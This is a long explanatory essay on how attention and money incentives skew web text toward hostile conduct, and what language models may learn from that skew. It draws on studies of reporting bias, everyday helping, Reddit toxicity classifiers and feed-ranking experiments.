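# How incentives distort web text, and what language models learn from it about human conduct

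## What a language model can learn about people from text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn about human behaviour mostly from text that people have put online. People wrote much of that text to gain attention or money, and a post about a furious argument may earn more of both than one about an uneventful afternoon. Text can therefore show a kind of conduct much more or much less often than it occurs in life. The difference between the two rates is the skew. Whether a model learns this skew, and in what form, matters to anyone who uses the model to moderate a forum or stand in for survey respondents.

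### How a model learns from text

Training begins with pretraining, the longest stage. Developers gather a very large collection of text, called a corpus, and run the model through it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

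Training improves a model's predictions by reducing a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. Suppose that in web text a complaint follows the words "my landlord" in a fraction q of cases, and that the model gives a complaint the probability p. Its average penalty is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p equals q. So the model does best by matching how often complaints follow those words in text, regardless of how often landlords deserve them.

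Real models come fairly close to the ideal in at least one respect. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found base models, meaning models that have gone through pretraining and nothing more, to be remarkably well calibrated on the meaning of their answers to open-ended questions. (A model is calibrated in this sense if an answer that turns up in, for example, 70% of its samples is right about 70% of the time.)

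A base model continues whatever document it is given, whether that is half a recipe or half a quarrel. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, argue that predicting the rest of a forum discussion means simulating the people in it, including their goals and personalities as well as their writing styles. One of their examples is a short story completed by the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda wants a reference from her former colleague David, who is secretly after the same job, and David writes a lukewarm one. To produce this, the model needs some representation of what each character wants and believes. David's rivalry also gives the story its plot, since the author would have had very little to tell if he had simply written a good reference.

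Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on example answers, still by next-word prediction, and then adjust it to raise the scores that human or automated raters give its answers. Both steps move the model away from the frequencies of ordinary text. Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that the example answers have their own distribution, because their makers included only helpful ones. Raters score each answer separately, so a model scores highest by always giving the best-rated reply. In practice, developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model. Marks and his co-authors describe the whole process as refining one character, the Assistant, out of the many that a base model can simulate, though they are unsure how complete that account is.

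### Why text frequencies are not event frequencies

Wagner and Abend argue that a base model's probabilities would match the world only if its training data consisted entirely of faithful reports of events, in the proportions in which the events happen. They point out that even for a coin toss, models tend to write "heads" more often than "tails", apparently because of biases in their training data. A model that reproduces such a bias is not making an error by the standard of pretraining.

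The best-known source of the mismatch is reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) demonstrated it by counting phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" occurred about 2.8 million times, "breathed" about 725,000 times and "hugged" about 610,000 times. "Was late" appeared fifteen times as often as "was on time". "Won the race" appeared more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners.

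Gordon and Van Durme trace the pattern to two habits of considerate writers. Writers leave out what they expect readers to know, so they might mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two. They also write about what interests others. A scratch on the left bicep is unusual but goes unreported because it interests no one, while a death in a fire is reported no matter how many fires there have been. The bias also varies by genre. Sports pages over-report matches and encyclopedias over-report other things, so a single measurement of the bias can't be used to correct all text.

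Distortion in writing about human conduct predates the web and extends well beyond it. *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (2020) describes an earlier study that compared coverage of deaths in two American newspapers over six months of 1975 with mortality statistics. The newspapers under-reported every form of disease and over-represented violent and catastrophic deaths.

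An article about a murder only describes it, but an insult posted under a video is itself a hostile act. A corpus therefore contains both hostile acts and descriptions of them, and both contribute to the same next-word statistics.

### Whether models correct for what goes unsaid

A model that merely copied phrase counts would rank murder as more common than breathing. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) found that early language models did somewhat better. They could partly fill in frequent actions and properties that writers leave unstated, but they overestimated very rare ones and so amplified the bias in their corpus. Colour became the standard test, since writers mention green bananas more often than yellow ones. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared small models' colour associations with human judgements and found them closer to the text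 than to human perception. On average, the models amplified the bias by 5% for objects of one colour and 6% for objects of several.

Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that larger models agreed more with human judgement about the typical colours of objects. They asked models to complete sentences such as "It is known that most bananas have the color" for 521 objects whose typical colours people had rated. For objects with a single typical colour, choosing the colour that occurs most often beside the object's name in Google Books gave the right answer 43.9% of the time, and the small models did no better. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest version of GPT-3 reached 82.3% and the largest version of Google's PaLM 80.8%. As the models grew, their agreement with the phrase counts levelled off or fell. Without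 the examples, the two largest models scored only 71.2% and 53.0%, so accuracy also depended a good deal on the prompt.

Gordon and Van Durme suggested that a model could learn ordinary facts that writers don't state, because sentences about something else can imply them. "Both my legs hurt" implies that the speaker has two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people usually sleep every day. Liu and colleagues later raised the related possibility that large models learn how writers use words like "most", which tend to accompany typical cases rather than unusual ones.

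Other evidence is less encouraging. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) names reporting bias as a reason why models find it hard to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It also notes that the bias can affect people, since blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals are consistent with the thin information in what sighted people say. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from images with captions. Captions rarely mention how many people are in a photograph or what stands to the left of what. The researchers estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of billions of web images, contain real spatial information. Larger models, more data and captions translated from other languages did not supply the missing skills, but captions from annotators told to include such details did help. The scaling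 tests used older open models, so the result is better evidence about captions than about the limits of current systems.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a corpus contains many traces of the colour of a banana but almost none of the number of people behind a field. Everyday decency probably leaves many traces too, since advice columns, novels and thank-you notes are full of it, and complaints presuppose that people normally behave better. But the colour test only requires a model to rank yellow above green, and a model that ranks courtesy above hostility could still overestimate the rate of hostility ninefold. Neither the colour experiments nor the caption experiments measured beliefs about hostile conduct.

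### How large the skew could be

The size of a skew follows from two quantities. Let h be the share of hostile conduct in life, and let w be how many times likelier a hostile act is to be written, copied and kept in a corpus than any other act. If each ordinary act leaves one passage of text on average, each hostile act leaves w passages, and the hostile share of the text is

hw / (hw + 1 − h)

In an invented example, 1% of conduct is hostile (h = 1%), and hostile conduct is ten times as likely as other conduct to appear in text (w = 10). The hostile share in text is then 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.99), or about 9%. A filter that removes half of the hostile passages and nothing else halves w to 5. The share falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.99), or about 5%, which is still nearly five times the rate in life. The filter would have to remove nine in ten hostile passages to bring the share down to 1%.

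In practice, w can be very large. Gordon and Van Durme compared phrase counts from web text with American accident statistics for 2006, which list 4.3 million car crashes and 83 plane crashes. The text contained about 1.7 million mentions of car crashes and 600,000 of plane crashes. That is 0.4 mentions per car crash and about 7,300 per plane crash, so w is roughly 18,000. The ratio is crude, because people also write about crashes in other years, in other countries and in films, but no plausible correction would bring it near 1.

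The chances of being written, copied and kept multiply, so modest preferences at each stage can produce a large w. If a hostile act is twice as likely as other acts to be written down, is copied two and a half times as often and survives filtering twice as often, w is 10. The hostile share of text also depends heavily on h, the hostile share of conduct. If h were 5% instead of 1%, the same w would make about 34% of text hostile. To judge how skewed a real corpus is, we need an estimate of ordinary conduct as well as data on what the corpus contains.

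### Three meanings of "absorbing the skew"

Even when a corpus is heavily skewed, its effect on a model is an open question. People who say that a model has absorbed the web's hostility may mean that it is hostile to the people it talks to, insulting or belittling them. They may mean that it overestimates the role of malice when it predicts or explains what people do. Or they may mean that it caricatures groups, so that the pensioners or party supporters it writes about are more alike, or more different from everyone else, than real ones are.

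Claims about a model's behaviour, its expectations of people, and its caricatures of groups each need a different measurement. For behaviour, researchers collect a model's replies and run them through a classifier that estimates how rude or hateful they are. For expectation, they have to compare the model's predictions with what people did, or with what people predict of each other. Caricature is visible only in how much the model varies the opinions it gives to members of a group, because a model could get the group's average opinion exactly right while giving every member that same opinion.

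Results on how a model treats people do not carry over to what it predicts about them. A call-centre worker who is courteous to everybody may privately believe that most callers are lying, and a brusque colleague may judge them quite accurately. Models have a more specific reason for this mismatch, because post-training mostly rates the assistant's own replies and so may teach it politeness without correcting its predictions about strangers. The direction of any error is also hard to guess. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found that models attributed less malice to a whistleblower than people did, whereas in *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) open models predicted too much anger and disgust in people who witness a breach of a social norm.

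A model's estimate of how people behave also depends on how it is elicited. Wagner and Abend distinguish the probability a model assigns to a piece of text from the probability it outputs when asked for one. If a base model continues a forum thread with an insult, that may be an accurate prediction for that forum. After post-training, the same system could give a low and sensible figure when asked what share of people would respond with an insult.

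A model might know hostile speech without adopting it, because next-word prediction rewards learning where each kind of speech occurs. Words that are likely in a flame war are often unlikely in an encyclopedia. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested this with two models of 1.6 billion parameters, one trained normally and one trained with each document's web address placed before its text. They sampled 4,096 passages from each model with no prompt, and another 4,096 with the address of the English Wikipedia as the prompt. The address lowered the average toxicity score of both models, though more for the one trained with addresses. Ordinary pretraining had evidently also taught the other model to link tone to source.

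A model can also represent hostility internally without displaying it. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) had the open model OLMo-3 write both as a malicious character and as a harmless one. They used the average difference between its internal activations in the two cases as a direction for "evil", and adding this direction to the model's activations made other output more malicious. They built a direction for "impolite" the same way. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and directions taken from the base model still worked on the finished assistant, though post-training had weakened their effect.

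What a model learns from one kind of text can affect how it behaves in other contexts. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models that received further training on third-person stories about human characters. The assistant could take on the characters' traits, even though the stories offered no direct evidence about how it should behave. A model may well confine hostile speech to the contexts where it is common, but next-word prediction doesn't guarantee this. The only way to find out how much carries over to other contexts is to train models on hostile text and compare them with models given the same training on other text.

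## Setting a baseline: how online speech differs from everyday conduct

To calculate a skew, we need h, the hostile share of ordinary conduct. We can't estimate it from written accounts, because their accuracy is what we're testing. The best substitutes are studies in which researchers recorded what people did. Each study covers one kind of conduct in a few kinds of places, and none measures hostile acts as a share of all acts. But they do show how people usually behave when somebody needs something from them.

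### Everyday conduct on the record

People usually help when the favour is small. *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* (Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues, 2023) analysed video of families, friends and neighbours cooking, eating, doing housework and talking. The 41 hours of recordings cover 363 people and eight languages on five continents. About once every two minutes, somebody signalled a need for immediate help, for instance by asking for a knife or visibly struggling to reach a light switch. In the 950 cases that ended in help, refusal or silence, the other person helped 752 times, refused 90 times and ignored the request 108 times. The rate of help, 79%, was no higher among relatives than among friends. About three-quarters of refusals came with a reason, such as being busy, and only six were a bare "no".

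The same recordings show how a skew can begin before anyone writes anything down. In most of the languages, people usually helped without speaking. But people voiced 73 of the 75 refusals that the researchers could classify. A complete transcript of what people said in these kitchens would therefore include nearly every refusal and miss much of the help.

Rossi and colleagues left out children, strangers and institutional settings such as service counters, and they studied only favours that took almost no effort. The participants had also agreed to the filming, so the videos probably contain little of what people do only when they think nobody is watching.

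Public conflicts are a harder test of decency. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined security-camera footage of 219 conflicts in the centres of Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town, from heated disagreements to serious violence. Bystanders counted as intervening if they gestured for calm, stepped between the parties, pulled an aggressor away, or consoled or helped a victim. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, with no detectable difference between the three countries. Many people believe that bystanders rarely help, partly because the media reported that 38 people watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in 1964 for half an hour and did nothing. Later research has questioned that report.

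In the footage, someone nearly always helped, but on average 3.8 of about 16 bystanders intervened, so about three in four did not. Anyone who quotes a baseline therefore has to specify whether it counts events or people.

Estimates of how often bystanders intervene also depend on the type of record. Philpot and colleagues cite a 1983 study of official case files in which bystanders tried to mediate in 10.8% of incidents, and a 2017 study of police files in which they intervened in 73.8%. Researchers taking notes in bars saw bystanders calm things down in 26% to 40% of assaults. The studies used different definitions, but Philpot and colleagues suspect that case files and observers' notes also leave out much of what happens in a chaotic scene.

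Video evidence also has gaps. The footage was silent, so the study didn't count bystanders who only shouted "calm down". It also didn't count those who intervened aggressively. The cameras covered nightlife and business districts, where some bystanders had probably been drinking. And since the operators started recording when they noticed signs of trouble, the study can't show how often people come into conflict.

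Honesty towards strangers is much more variable. In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had research assistants hand in 17,303 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels, museums, post offices and public offices in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each assistant told an employee that they had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it and hurried off. The wallets were transparent, with the owner's email address on a business card inside. Employees contacted the owner of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those containing the equivalent of $13.45. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15, and the rate rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one.

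Country averages ranged from 14% to 76%, so no single figure could serve as a baseline for text from the whole world. An employee who never wrote may have been dishonest, busy or forgetful, and the experiment provides no way to distinguish between these explanations. Scientific American points out that it also doesn't show what passers-by do with wallets they find in the street.

Cohn and colleagues also asked 299 people to predict the American results. On average, they expected employees to report 73% of the wallets without money, 65% of those with the smaller sum and 55% of those with the larger one. A group of 279 economists came closer but also failed to predict that reporting would rise with the sum. The first group's estimate for the wallets without money was, if anything, generous, so general cynicism about people doesn't explain the error. The forecasters wrongly assumed that more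 employees would give in to temptation as the sum grew.

All three studies miss abuse in private. *Bystander Intervention in Intimate Partner Violence*, a review of research on violence between partners, indicates how uncertain the figures are. In Western studies, between 26% and 76% of participants said they had intervened or somebody had intervened for them. In Beijing and Seoul, only 2.45% to 4.5% reported that a friend or relative had taken protective action. Such surveys can reveal little about abuse that nobody else knew of. An estimate of h from kitchens, streets and service counters is therefore probably too low, which would make any text look more skewed than it is.

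### Who writes the hostile posts

On social media, a small share of users writes most of the text. Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024), in their review *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, compare the result to a fairground mirror that enlarges extreme voices and shrinks moderate ones. According to TechSpot, Van Bavel says the most active 10% of users post about 97% of political tweets. Reddit is divided into many thousands of discussion communities, and Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, cite a 2018 finding that 1% of them start 74% of conflicts. Neither figure measures how many people are hostile, because a political tweet can be civil and one community can have many members.

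For *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022), Kumar, Hancock and colleagues collected 2.2 billion comments from January 2020 to June 2021. They scored the English ones with Perspective, a set of toxicity classifiers from Google, and flagged every account with at least one comment scoring above 0.9 for "severe toxicity" on a scale from 0 to 1. The 929,000 flagged accounts made up 3.1% of the total and had written 33.3% of all comments.

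If 100 accounts write 1,000 comments between them, the 3 flagged accounts write 330, or 110 each. The other 97 write 670, or about 7 each. A flagged account therefore writes about 16 times as many comments as an ordinary one.

The 33% covers everything the flagged accounts wrote, toxic or not, and about 97% of it was not toxic by the researchers' measure. Toxic comments made up 0.8% of all comments on the site. The flagged accounts wrote all of them by definition, because Kumar and colleagues did not count toxic comments from anyone else.

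The flagging rule also produces some of the concentration, since people who post more have more chances to be flagged. If all users were equally hostile and one comment in 1,000 scored above 0.9, which is close to the site's real rate, a user with 600 comments, the average for flagged accounts, would have a 45% chance of being flagged. A user with 39 comments, the average for everyone else, would have a 4% chance. Heavy posters would be overrepresented among flagged accounts despite being no more hostile than other users. Real users do differ in hostility, and Kumar and colleagues class 71% of the flagged accounts as occasional abusers and 4.3% as serial ones.

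People tend to think the flagged group is much larger than it is. Lee and colleagues surveyed 1,090 Americans, explained how the Reddit study had defined toxic comments, and asked what share of accounts had posted one. The average guess was 41%. The respondents had understood the definition, since in one survey they sorted real comments much as the classifier had. In another, they guessed that toxic accounts write 38% of Reddit's text, close to the actual 33%.

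A language model could make the same mistake. Training on next-word prediction adds up the penalties for prediction errors across tokens, so sixteen comments count the same whether one person wrote them or sixteen people did. Surveys of humans can't show whether models actually make this mistake.

Respondents who spent more time on Reddit were no more and no less accurate, and people tend to overestimate small groups of every kind, so these results don't even show that reading Reddit misled the human respondents. Lee and colleagues also told a randomly chosen group the true figures. Compared with a control group, those people felt better afterwards and saw less moral decline in the country, but they were just as cynical and no more trusting of human nature.

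### How toxicity scores go wrong

The 3.1% figure depends heavily on where the researchers set the cut-off. The table below shows how the share of accounts with at least one "toxic" comment grows as the cut-off falls, according to Lee and colleagues' reanalysis of the Reddit data. The last two columns come from Kumar and colleagues, who read samples of high-scoring comments and judged how many really were toxic.

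| Cut-off | Accounts with a comment above it | Really toxic, in flagged accounts | Really toxic, in other accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.1% | 79% | no such comments |
| 0.8 | 13.9% | 72% | 29% |
| 0.7 | 20.6% | 68% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 33.1% | 56% | 19% |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the public's guess of 41% looks much more reasonable, but many of the extra accounts included at that level are mistakes. The same score is much weaker evidence against someone with no record of abuse. At a cut-off of 0.8, the classifier was correct on 72% of the comments from accounts that already had a flag and only 29% of those from other accounts.

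A strict cut-off has the opposite fault of missing nearly everything. Kumar and colleagues tested the classifiers on 16,000 Reddit comments, each of which five people had rated. With the cut-off at 0.9, the severe-toxicity classifier had a precision of 0.75, meaning that three-quarters of the comments it picked out were toxic in the raters' view. Its F1 score was only 0.02. F1 combines precision, P, with recall, R, the share of all toxic comments that a classifier finds:

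F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A precision of 0.75 and an F1 score of 0.02 imply a recall of about 0.01, so the classifier found roughly one in a hundred of the comments that the raters considered at least moderately toxic. Perspective's general toxicity classifier found about one in six at the same cut-off, but nearly half of the comments it flagged were false positives. Kumar and colleagues deliberately favored precision and acknowledge that they undercount toxic comments, so the true share on Reddit is probably well above 0.8%.

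Many of these errors arise because a classifier trained on comments labelled by human raters mainly learns which wording tends to go with the label "toxic". It usually can't tell who is speaking to whom, or why. If the raters don't know a dialect, they may mistake a friendly greeting for an insult, and the classifier will then repeat their mistake for everyone who talks that way. A woman who quotes the abuse she has received may score as high as the man who sent it. Irony can cause errors in both directions, since friends insult each other fondly and enemies exchange sarcastic compliments. The classifier may also miss polite hostility entirely. David's lukewarm reference for Linda, in the story that Claude's base model completed, contains no rude words, yet it could do her more harm than an insult.

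On Reddit, Kumar and colleagues found that many high toxicity scores came from sexual talk between consenting adults, so they removed all communities marked as adults-only, along with 79 million comments. They also traced a spike in toxic comments in August 2020 to an automated campaign against a bot that encouraged kinder language. The classifier was right to label those comments toxic, but they are weak evidence of how people treat each other.

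People can find such errors by reading samples of the text and checking the scores separately for each dialect, community or type of author. A single accuracy figure for all of Reddit would have hidden the gap between 72% and 29%. Low-scoring comments need checking too, because polite hostility gets low scores. Friendly swearing makes a corpus look more hostile than it is, while polite hostility makes it look less hostile. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and both affect any filter that relies on the scores.

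### Whether people are worse online

Bor and Petersen (2021) argue in *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility* that people who are hostile in political discussions online are also hostile in person, and that the internet makes them easier to see. In eight studies with 8,434 participants, they found little support for the popular explanation that anonymity and distance make otherwise peaceful people hostile.

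In four of the surveys, three in the United States and one in Denmark, people reported how often they did things like make offensive or threatening political comments, both online and offline. Bor and Petersen report in their appendix that the correlation between online and offline hostility was between 0.80 and 0.89. The average level of hostility was about the same in both settings, and slightly higher offline in one American survey. Hostile people tended to score high on a questionnaire about taking risks for status, in which they rated, for example, whether they would enjoy being famous and powerful despite a high risk of assassination.

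People witnessed more hostility online than offline. On a scale from 0 to 1, Danes rated how often they saw someone insult a stranger at 0.17 offline and 0.38 online. For insults to themselves, the figures were 0.11 and 0.15. Americans showed the same pattern with smaller differences. The increase is mostly in attacks on strangers, which people would not be close enough to hear in ordinary life. On Reddit, under 1% of comments were toxic, but 55% of accounts had posted in a thread that contained one. Hostile people may also be overrepresented in online political discussion. *Does the Internet Make Us Hostile?*, Khan's summary for the American Political Science Association, reports that people who were not hostile tended to avoid such discussion in two of three samples.

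A later study by Bor and three colleagues covered 15,202 people in 30 countries. *Social media users tend to face more political hostility* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in every country, people who were hostile online were also hostile offline. Respondents reported more online hostility in countries with less democracy or greater income inequality, which is another reason to doubt that one baseline fits all text.

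This evidence is self-reported. Respondents who answer two similar sets of questions in a row may try to be consistent, which would raise the correlation. The later study included a dice game designed to detect people who adjust their answers to look good, and its results suggested that participants were being honest about their hostility. Bor and Petersen's own figures also leave some room for the popular explanation. In two of the surveys, people talked about politics less often online than face to face but reported about as much hostility in both settings, so the average online conversation may have been more hostile.

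If Bor and Petersen are right, a hostile post is accurate evidence about the person who wrote it, and the distortion is in how often such people appear. Their account also implies that a political thread should be compared with a political argument in a pub, where tempers may be just as short, rather than with a request for a knife. By that comparison, the skew in political text could be fairly small. A corpus could still give a heavily skewed picture of life in general, because political argument takes up much more of the web than of most people's day.

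None of these studies measured the toxicity of everyday talk with the score that Kumar and colleagues applied to Reddit. Without that figure, we can't tell from a rate of 0.8%, or even one several times higher, whether Reddit is more hostile than ordinary conversation.

An insult that ten thousand people see is only one comment in a training set, unless others quote or repost it. The size of the audience may explain why people find the web so hostile, but it does not by itself make the text more hostile. The text becomes more hostile only if hostile people write more than others do, or if their posts are copied and kept more often, and both depend partly on what platforms reward.

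## How attention and money change what people write online

Most social media platforms sell advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer. Their algorithms rank posts largely by how likely each user is to react, and hostile posts often get strong reactions. This ranking changes which posts people see, but a model trained on the web doesn't necessarily learn mainly from the posts at the top of their feeds, because a crawler, the program that downloads web pages for a corpus, collects what people have written rather than what their feeds show them.

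Ranking can affect a corpus in only three ways: it can change what people write, lead them to copy and quote some posts more than others, and shape the votes and share counts that some developers use to choose training text. Researchers know much more about what gets attention than about any of these effects.

### What gets attention

Political posts spread further when they mention the other side. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted the words in each post that referred to the poster's political opponents (the out-group), such as rival politicians' names or labels like "leftist", and the words that referred to the poster's own side. They then estimated the factor by which each extra word of either kind multiplied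 the expected number of shares, controlling for the account's number of followers and whether the post had a link or picture.

On average, each word about the opposing side was associated with 67% more shares, so a post with two such words would be expected to get about 2.8 times as many shares as a post with none. The increase per word was 41% for news outlets and 99% for politicians. Words about the author's own side had no reliable association with shares. Each word expressing negative emotion was associated with 14% more shares, and each positive one with 5% fewer.

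The word lists count any mention of an opponent, hostile or not. One of the most widely shared posts from the liberal outlets simply announced that President Trump had been impeached. But each out-group word was also associated with more than twice as many "angry" reactions on Facebook, so many of these posts probably provoked hostility. The study is correlational, and a scandal can produce both more mentions of a politician and more shares. It also covers professional communicators in a polarised country. Rathje and colleagues note that the most-emailed New York Times articles tend to be more positive.

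Share counts can't show how much of this is due to ranking and how much to readers' own choices. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, separated the two on Twitter. In February 2023, they recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm picked for each of 806 American users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated both sets in random order. The algorithm's picks expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the out-group, by 0.24. (A standard deviation here measures how much the latest tweets varied.) For political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75.

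Milli and colleagues also asked whether users wanted to see tweets like these. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection to a chronological one overall, but preferred the chronological selection for political tweets. When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell. Almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

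A newer audit suggests why the algorithm's selections differ from what users want. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to express those users' values, but the values the algorithm promoted were, on average, negatively correlated with them. Ranking gave more exposure to posts about tradition, security and obeying rules, and less to posts about caring for others. Users' likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies matched less well, perhaps because people reply to things they object to. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the algorithm can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

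Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation experimentally, and their data on individual engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people. If they are right, though, it matters a good deal for training text, because replies add new words to the web and likes do not. An algorithm that favours posts people argue with could increase the amount of argument on the web without making anyone angrier.

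### Whether likes teach people to express outrage

A two-week audit can't show how ranking changes what people write over the years. Milli and colleagues point out that if Twitter users had already learned to write the kind of tweets the algorithm ranks highly, tweets in the chronological feed would be angrier too, and the comparison would understate the algorithm's effect.

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, looked for this kind of learning in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court nomination, and half about a passenger United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane. A classifier identified tweets expressing moral outrage, meaning anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. The researchers then tested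 whether the likes and shares a user's outrage received one day predicted how much outrage the user expressed the next. They controlled for how often the user tweeted, the user's outrage over the past week and the response to the user's other tweets.

The effect was small. If the response to a user's outrage doubled, for example from 5 likes and shares to 10, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage on the next day of tweeting. Somebody who would have written 40 outraged tweets would write about 41. Brady and colleagues argue that such effects can build up over time and across a large network. They may, but for the effect to build up in one user, that user's likes and shares would have to keep growing rapidly. If each doubling added 2.5%, ten doublings would take a user from 5 likes to 5,120 and raise their outrage by 28%.

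Likes had less effect on people who had been tweeting for longer, possibly because they had already adjusted to their audience. Likes also had less effect in ideologically extreme networks, where people expressed more outrage to begin with. Users there may have learned what was normal by reading other people's tweets.

Tweet histories can't establish that likes caused the outrage, so Brady and colleagues ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through a mock Twitter feed that was either mostly outraged or entirely neutral. They then chose 30 times between an outraged tweet and a neutral one to "post", and saw how many likes it got. When outrage earned more likes, participants chose it increasingly often. Those who had seen the outraged feed mostly picked the outraged tweet even on their first choice, before they had received any likes. In the second experiment, neutral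 tweets earned more likes for the people who had seen the neutral feed, and those people learned to choose neutral tweets. Participants evidently learned to choose whatever the audience rewarded. But they chose from ready-made tweets and had instructions to collect likes, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to how much likes change what people write outside the laboratory.

People who make a living from posts have stronger reasons to adapt. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites earlier research in which some creators believed that algorithms favour provocative material and changed their work because of it. Such a belief affects what creators publish even if it is wrong. Platforms can also pay creators directly. In the mathematical model in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a platform rewards creators with exposure, money or both, and its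 choices help determine which creators and kinds of content survive. Rewards could therefore change a corpus by changing who keeps writing, even if no writer changes what they write.

### Whether people write less hostile text when they see less of it

The most direct evidence that feeds affect writing comes from Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension that recorded what they saw and wrote on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding posts and comments with a toxicity score above 0.3 from 391 participants chosen at random. It did this for six weeks without notifying them, and it did not hide their own posts. It hid about 7% of the content, which reduced the average toxicity of what they saw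 in the browser by 73%.

The posts and comments those people wrote also became less toxic. Their average toxicity score fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. There was no significant change on YouTube, where people mainly watch videos. The absolute changes were small because most of what people write is mild. On Twitter, the score fell by 0.019 from an average of 0.075.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues describe toxicity as contagious, but participants may simply have had fewer provocations to answer, because the extension had hidden many of them. Their habits may not have changed at all, in which case their old tone would return once the posts were no longer hidden. In a survey after the experiment, they rated the toxicity of sample posts about the same as the control group did, which gives no sign that their standards had changed, although only half of the participants answered.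 Whatever the cause, they wrote less hostile text while the extension was running, so a crawler would have found less of it.

The experiment also shows why a platform might hesitate to hide such posts. Hiding them reduced time on Facebook by 9% and the number of advertisements people saw there by 27%. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. They did so out of curiosity, since opening the comments took time and earned them nothing.

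*The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* describes an older experiment that supports the same conclusion. In 2014, Facebook employees and academic colleagues reported that filtering emotional posts out of people's feeds changed the emotional language those people used.

The largest experiment suggests that people's own tastes matter more than their feeds. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) studied users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok. Two million users saw randomly chosen posts instead of a personalised feed, while 6 million others kept theirs. The study focused on toxic posts about minorities, especially Muslims. The random feed led users to view 27% fewer toxic posts and share 20% fewer, but they shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw. They also spent 35% less time on the platform.

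Users who had seen the most toxic posts now saw 49% fewer, but many of them used the platform less and spent more time on other platforms. The least exposed users, who would have seen 10 toxic posts in a month, saw 13 and did not share more of them. Political attitudes did not differ measurably between the random and personalised groups afterwards. Kalra estimates from a model of users' behaviour that a 1% fall in exposure to toxic posts reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16%.

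Experiments on American platforms have produced similar null results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2023), researchers showed people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. The time people spent on Facebook did not change significantly, and they reacted to the remaining like-minded posts at a higher rate. Milli and colleagues cite another experiment, by Guess and colleagues, in which changes to ranking on Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on how much people disliked the opposing party.

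These experiments allow a rough estimate of how much ranking adds to hostile writing. In the browser experiment, a 73% cut in exposure reduced the toxicity of people's writing by 25% to 30%, or 0.34% to 0.41% for each 1% cut in exposure. Kalra's figure for sharing is 0.16%. The random feed in India produced 27% fewer toxic views than the personalised feed, so the personalised feed produced about 37% more than the random one (1 / 0.73 = 1.37). Multiplying 37% by 0.16 and by 0.41 gives an increase in hostile text of between 6% and 15%. In the formula for the hostile share of text, this would multiply w, the relative chance that a hostile act ends up in text, by only 1.06 to 1.15.

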